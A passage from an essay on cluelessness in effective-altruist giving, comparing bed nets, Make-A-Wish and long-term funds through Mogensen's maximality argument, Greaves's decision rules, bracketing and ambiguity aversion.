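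Part of the case for the strong form comes from Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who knew a future discovery now would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either, since it depends heavily on what people know. The rest comes from evidence about forecasting. Kruus cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions declined towards chance within about five years. Tarsney thinks Tetlock's conclusion may be too gloomy, because accuracy stayed significantly above chance.

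Lock-in is a partial answer to this evidence. To judge whether a project reduces the risk of extinction, a donor needs to predict events only up to the possible catastrophe. But to judge whether preventing extinction is good, the donor needs some view about the million years afterwards.

Kruus argues that if we are entirely ignorant, we should have equal credence in a good future and a bad one. The expected value of the distant future is then zero, and only the people the catastrophe would kill count. Greaves and MacAskill's conservative figures imply that $1 billion would cut the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives in expectation, or 0.008 lives per $100, about a third of what bed nets achieve. Kruus also concludes that on the strong form, some global health charities are more cost-effective than preventing extinction.

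It is doubtful that ignorance justifies an expected value of zero. Equal credences require evidence that bears equally on both sides, and failed forecasts do not provide it. One reason to expect a good future is that people try to make their own lives go well, but people are also often indifferent to the suffering of animals, which is a reason to expect a bad one. These reasons differ in kind, and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness.

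This makes matters worse for work on extinction. Suppose that a good future would be worth 10^14 good lives and a bad one would be equally bad. A 50.01 per cent chance of a good future raises the benefit from 0.008 lives per $100 to 0.028, just above bed nets, while a 49.99 per cent chance means the gift does harm. Nobody can defend a credence about the next million years that precisely.

A longtermist can avoid the problem by trying to improve the future rather than ensure that there is one. In many of the AI scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill describe, a large population exists whatever we do, but we can affect how well its members live. Making their lives better is worthwhile even if the future as a whole is worse than no future at all. It also appeals to people who think nothing is lost when someone never comes into existence.

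This is a good reply to Kruus's argument about extinction, because a donor can think a permanent dictatorship worse than a free society without knowing whether either is good overall. But the reply doesn't show which policies make dictatorship less likely. Slowing one country's AI programme, for example, might let a worse government take the lead. Persson and Savulescu also question attempts to lock in good values. They agree values could become permanent, but think concern for the far future is unlikely to be among them while people remain partial to themselves and those close to them.

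### Possibilities nobody has thought of

People in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future would probably not have thought of hastening the scientific revolution. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that such people might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. We may be in a similar position. Philosophers use the term "conscious unawareness" for knowing that there are relevant possibilities one has not thought of.

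Greaves and MacAskill do not think it requires a different way of making decisions, and they give three reasons:

- Our models always leave out detail. A finer description might change our verdict, but so might any new fact, and neither makes it irrational to act on what we know now.
- We can add a catch-all to the list of possibilities, covering everything we haven't thought of, and give it a probability.
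- Even if the best long-term project has not occurred to anyone, their argument needs only one project that is much better than bed nets.

The second reason matters most, because a donor who includes the catch-all must also assign it a value. Suppose 90 per cent of the donor's credence is in possibilities they can describe, on which a $100 gift does as much good as saving 100 lives. These possibilities contribute 90 lives to the expected value. The gift is still good overall unless its average effect in the remaining 10 per cent is worse than the loss of 900 lives. Since the future may contain 10^14 people or more, it is hard to rule out an average loss that large, and just as hard to rule out a benefit of the same size.

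Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends indeterminate beliefs over best guesses, argued in 2026 that unawareness also makes it indeterminate whether long-term work is good or bad in expectation. If he is right, Greaves's favourite response to cluelessness faces the same problem as bed nets.

A defender of long-term work could reply that wholly unimagined possibilities are a case of simple cluelessness. If we know nothing about them, we have no more reason to expect them to make a gift worse than better, so they cancel out. This is plausible if we have no inkling of them. But a donor often has partial knowledge, such as a suspicion that regulating AI will change international politics in ways nobody has worked out, and history gives us reason to think that such considerations can reverse a verdict. Greaves and MacAskill say that their numbers are reasonable after taking unawareness into account, but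 they do not show that the considerations we are missing cancel out.

DiGiovanni's argument doesn't support preferring bed nets, since they also have unimagined effects. If the argument succeeds, it supports the weaker claim Greaves made in the interview, that cluelessness should unsettle both sides, and undermines the stronger claim in her talk.

Greaves and MacAskill also answer doubts about particular projects by proposing to fund research or save the money. Even if no long-term project is worth funding on present evidence, a study that found one could make later spending far more effective. A funder could also hold money in an endowment until a good opportunity appeared, and they estimate that the returns would outweigh the risk that later governments misuse it. They say this reply fails only if no present option can do much for the far future and it is nearly certain that no option ever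 will.

That sets a high bar for critics who think we cannot affect the far future, and a lower one for those who think we can but cannot tell in which direction. Research helps the second group only if its results can settle the direction, and Greaves has said that for some of these questions a lifetime of evidence would not be enough. Saving money postpones the choice, but whoever eventually spends it will also be unaware of some things that matter.

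## Mogensen's challenge and the choice of a decision rule

Donors who cannot tell which way the long-run effects go, and who cannot wait to find out, still have to choose. If their credences are imprecise, they need a rule for choosing when the functions in their representor disagree. Greaves compares three:

- On the liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative has higher expected value on every function. Most philosophers call this the maximality rule.
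- On the restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative has higher expected value on any function.
- On the supervaluational rule, an act is definitely permissible if no alternative beats it on any function, and definitely impermissible if some alternative beats it on each. Otherwise it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

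The rules differ on the donor whose gift to bed nets was worth anything from −20 to 100 years of healthy life. The liberal rule permits both giving and not giving. The restrictive rule forbids both, since each is worse than the other on some probability function. Under the supervaluational rule, neither is definitely permissible or definitely impermissible.

Greaves prefers the supervaluational rule because it best explains why cluelessness is so uncomfortable. Buridan's ass starves because it cannot choose between two equally good options, but most of us would simply pick one. If the liberal rule were correct, a clueless donor could do the same without worry. The restrictive rule puts the donor in a dilemma, but an odd one, because neither option involves anything abhorrent, such as a killing. If both options are forbidden and there is nothing more to say, the donor may as well pick at random.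 On the supervaluational rule, the donor has to do something definite and wants to be guided by what is permissible, but it is indefinite what is permissible.

This supports the rule only if the discomfort is reasonable. Greaves herself doubts that it is, because people don't feel it when they choose a job. The rule is also less useful than the liberal one for deciding what to do.

### Bed nets and Batkid

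In *Maximal cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen (2019) uses the maximality rule to reach a conclusion that most effective altruists would find absurd. His example is the Make-A-Wish Foundation, an American charity that grants wishes to critically ill children. It arranged for Miles Scott, a boy who completed treatment for leukaemia in 2013, to spend a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick, "Batkid". The event cost about $105,000. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for about $4,500, so the same money could have saved about 23 children.

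The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that people who want to do the most good will therefore choose the nets. Mogensen argues that they don't have to:

1. On any reasonable probability function, the difference in expected value between the two gifts comes almost entirely from their possible long-run effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is so incomplete and ambiguous that a rational donor's credences are imprecise, and spread widely enough that Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value on at least one function.
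3. The maximality rule is plausible enough that we cannot rule it out.

If all three are true, we cannot rule out that a donor who cares only about doing the most good is permitted to give to Make-A-Wish. Mogensen does not recommend this, and the two gifts need not be equally good.

Mogensen argues for the first premise much as Greaves does, by appealing to population size and the risk of extinction. He adds that less malaria could change that risk by affecting the environment and the pace of technological change.

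The second premise is harder to establish, and Mogensen admits that he cannot prove it. Philosophers have not agreed how widely credences should spread on given evidence. One proposal is that they should cover every objective chance the evidence leaves open. A counterexample is a coin drawn at random from an urn in which every coin biased towards heads has a partner equally biased towards tails. Its chance of landing heads could be almost anything, yet your credence should be exactly one half. Mogensen relies on the intuition that our evidence about bed nets is poor enough for a wide spread, and thinks that those who deny this have the burden of proof. The coin example does little to weaken that intuition, because the biases in the urn come in matched pairs, as the effects do in simple cluelessness, while the arguments about population growth do not.

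In support of the third premise, Mogensen considers two rival rules and finds both inadequate. The first, which he calls the liberal rule although it is stricter than Greaves's, permits an act only if it has the highest expected value on at least one function. With two options it agrees with maximality and so also permits Make-A-Wish, but with more options it might not. On a function where nets do harm by increasing the population, a family planning charity would presumably do more good than Make-A-Wish. If every other possible harm from nets had a similar remedy, Make-A-Wish would never have the highest expected value. Mogensen doubts that we know of such reliable remedies.

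He rejects this rule partly because it forbids a common and apparently reasonable pattern of choice. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. If a correct bet on the color of one drawn ball wins $100, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both preferences, because the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely.

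The other rival, Γ-maxmin, takes each option's lowest expected value on any of the probability functions and picks the option for which that value is highest. Mogensen thinks rationality may allow such pessimism but surely does not require it. The rule can also oblige people to pay to avoid free information.

Maximality also faces a serious objection, which Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. I offer you a bet that pays $15 if it stays dry and costs you $10 if it rains, and then a second bet with the outcomes reversed. Taking both guarantees you $5. But each bet on its own has a negative expected value on some probability function in your range, so maximality permits you to refuse first one and then the other. Mogensen concludes only that he knows of no rule that is better overall.

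Mogensen's conclusion that the donor may give to Make-A-Wish depends on the choice of decision rule. If Greaves's supervaluational rule is correct, it is indeterminate whether the gift is permissible.

Mogensen doubts that work on extinction risk fares any better. We have no good evidence that raising awareness of the dangers of synthetic biology or AI achieves its ultimate aim, and he sees no prospect of getting any. Donors have to rely on intuition, which has a poor record where it can be checked. He wants more research, but doesn't expect maximality to require long-term projects either. He made this argument a year before Greaves's talk, and it directly challenges the response she came to favour.

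Mogensen ends by saying that he is still inclined to believe the usual effective altruist rankings, although he cannot produce a decision theory that supports them. Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, objects that Mogensen gives no justification for this inclination and that his own arguments make it look arbitrary. The objection is fair, though Mogensen presents the inclination as a conviction that sceptics need not share. Buhler also thinks Mogensen understates our ignorance by leaving out considerations nobody has discovered yet.

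### Why a clearer sign is not enough

As an earlier example showed, a donor can be sure that a long-term gift does good in expectation and still be clueless about whether it is better than bed nets. Under the maximality rule, this deadlock is hard to break. Suppose, with invented figures, that a donor's representor contains just two functions. The options have these expected values, in years of healthy life relative to doing nothing:

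| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Bed nets | −900 | +1,100 |
| Long-term fund | +50 | +200 |

The fund is 950 years better than nets on the first function and 900 years worse on the second, so maximality permits either gift. If nets were the only charity, the donor could permissibly give or keep the money. Once the fund is available, keeping the money is no longer permissible, but giving to nets still is.

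A small improvement to the fund would not change this. If another donor's contribution made the fund 100 years better on both functions, it would be worth 150 years on the first and 300 on the second, and nets would still be better on the second. The improvement would have to exceed 900 years to settle the choice. If the two gifts had been exactly equally good, one extra year would have settled it.

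For the same reason, saving a child's life can fail to settle the choice between bed nets and Make-A-Wish. The years the child gains are small compared with the unknown effects, and when neither option can be ranked above the other, a small improvement to one may still leave them unranked.

### Ways out and what they cost

The simplest response is to insist on precise credences, as Lewis does. In the invented example, nets have the higher expected value if the donor gives the second function more than about 51.4 per cent of the weight, and the fund has the higher expected value if the weight is lower. Precise credences always produce an answer, but the donor would have to justify choosing 52 per cent rather than 51, or the reverse.

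Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, think that such numbers are arbitrary. They add that it is close to incoherent to accept this about ordinary probabilities and then demand precise weights for the functions in a representor. Our evidence about population growth is poor whether or not we like what follows from that. If it is absurd to permit choosing Batkid over 23 children, the fault could therefore lie in the maximality rule rather than in the imprecise credences.

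Another response is to allow that we may be clueless but let the more confident views determine the choice. Suppose you give 99 per cent credence to the view that we are clueless about an intervention and 1 per cent to a view on which it clearly benefits the far future. If you give almost no credence to the view that it clearly does harm, the 1 per cent seems enough to favour the intervention. This works if being clueless means expecting no difference on average, but it can fail if being clueless means having imprecise credences. Suppose the intervention is worth anything from −1,000 to +1,000 on the clueless view and +5,000 on the confident view. Its overall expected value then ranges from −940 to +1,040, so its sign is still unclear. The value on the confident view would have to exceed 99,000 to make the whole range positive. Longtermists may well think the future is large enough for that,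 but a larger future also widens the range on the clueless view.

Kollin and colleagues, who include Anthony DiGiovanni, propose "bracketing", which means leaving out the effects we are clueless about. The donor looks for the largest group of beneficiaries for whom one option is clearly better in total, and chooses on behalf of that group. In their example, a donation for bed nets is worth 10 to a child who would otherwise get malaria, and a donation to Make-A-Wish is worth 1 to a sick child. The value for future generations is −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 with the wish and somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8 with the nets. The total expected value is 6 for the wish and anywhere from −60 to 15 for the nets, so neither is clearly better. If we bracket out future generations, the nets are better, with a value of 10 compared with 1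 for the wish.

Greaves compared ignoring the far future to searching under a lamppost. Bracketing is more principled, because it ignores effects when they are unclear rather than when they are distant. The victims of her red button would still count, since we know that pressing it harms them. The authors think that in practice their theory favours near-term work, because long-term projects can backfire. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

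The obvious version of the theory, which drops each beneficiary we are clueless about one at a time, can choose an option that is certain to be worse overall. Suppose one option gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 to either Ben or Cat, depending on an event whose probability is completely unknown. The other gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cat would get nothing under the first. We don't know which option is better for Ben, or which is better for Cat. If we drop both of them, we choose the first option for Ann's sake, although it gives a total of 11 units and the second gives 20. Kollin and colleagues therefore consider groups of beneficiaries, and Ben and Cat together clearly do better with the second option.

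Their preferred version still has drawbacks. In *Bracketing cluelessness*, a shorter account of the theory, Clifton (2025) accepts that there may be several largest groups with conflicting interests. A campaign against eating meat might spare farmed animals great suffering but leave more habitat for wild animals, whose lives may be bad. If we are clueless about the combined effect on both groups, the farmed animals' interests count for the campaign, the wild animals' interests count against it, and bracketing gives no advice.

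It is also unclear what a beneficiary is. Our acts change who will exist, which makes it hard to compare outcomes person by person. One could compare them by region of space and time instead, but these regions don't seem to matter morally in themselves.

Bracketing can also rank options in a circle. In the next example, which Kollin and colleagues give, the probability of the event is again completely unknown:

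| Option | First person | Second person, if the event happens | Second person, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

We are clueless about whether A or B is better for the second person and about which has the higher total, so we choose A for the sake of the first person. For the same reason, we choose B over C. But C has a higher total than A whatever happens, so we choose C over A. Someone who follows a cyclic ranking like this one trade at a time can end up with something strictly worse than they started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by assessing whole plans instead of single trades, though they are not confident that they have found the best way to do so, particularly when a donor could gather more information first.

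The deeper objection is that not knowing whether an effect is good or bad is no reason to treat it as zero. Proponents of bracketing reply that this objection assumes a particular view of how reasons combine, and that their theory fits common sense about cases like the donation. But much of their evidence for bracketing is the common-sense preference for bed nets, so bracketing adds little independent support for bed nets.

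### A better world or a bigger difference

A dislike of unclear odds might still give the donor a reason to choose the fund over nets. Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls that are red or black in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins, a preference called ambiguity aversion. One way to model it is to score each option by a weighted average of its highest and lowest expected values, with more than half the weight on the lowest. If the donor puts 60 per cent of the weight on the lowest value, bed nets score −100 in the invented example and the fund scores 110.

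Donors more often use ambiguity aversion to argue for bed nets, because trials narrow the range of reasonable estimates of what nets do, while estimates for work to prevent extinction are largely guesswork. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) note in passing that this argument overlooks the enormous ambiguity about the further effects of near-term projects, as Greaves had argued in her talk. Their main reply is that both arguments are about ambiguity in the difference the donor makes. A donor might instead be averse to ambiguity in how good the world will be, and these two kinds of aversion can conflict.

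For example, suppose that without any gift the world would be worth 2,000 on the first function and 0 on the second. A gift to nets would make it worth 1,100 on both, removing the ambiguity. A gift to the fund would make it worth 2,050 on the first and 200 on the second. With the same 60 per cent weight on the lowest value, nets now score 1,100 and the fund 940. A donor who wants to be surer of how the world turns out should therefore choose nets, while one who wants to be surer of their own contribution should choose the fund.

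Greaves and colleagues, who include Mogensen, think only concern for the world is true benevolence. They imagine Jon, who can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. If Jon wants to make the biggest difference he can, he will hope for the severe one. This preference is ugly, but it does no harm because Jon does not control the landslide.

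When several people are each averse to ambiguity about their own contribution, they can do less good together. Suppose two donors bet on the urns, with one ball drawn from each urn. One donor wins if the ball from their chosen urn is black, the other if it is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn does slightly more good. If both choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so they are certain to do more good if both choose the unknown urn than if both choose the known one. But if each is averse enough to ambiguity about how many lives they themselves save, both will choose the known urn.

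The authors accept that people may want to make a difference because it gives their lives meaning, and they don't claim that this is always wrong. Their case is weaker against ambiguity aversion than against risk aversion, which is the preference for a sure result over a gamble with the same average. Risk aversion about one's own contribution can lead even a single donor to choose an option that is plainly worse for the world, whereas the objection to ambiguity aversion depends on what several people do together. But anyone who gives to the long-term fund because its benefits are less ambiguous still needs to explain why that should matter to someone who only wants the world to be better.
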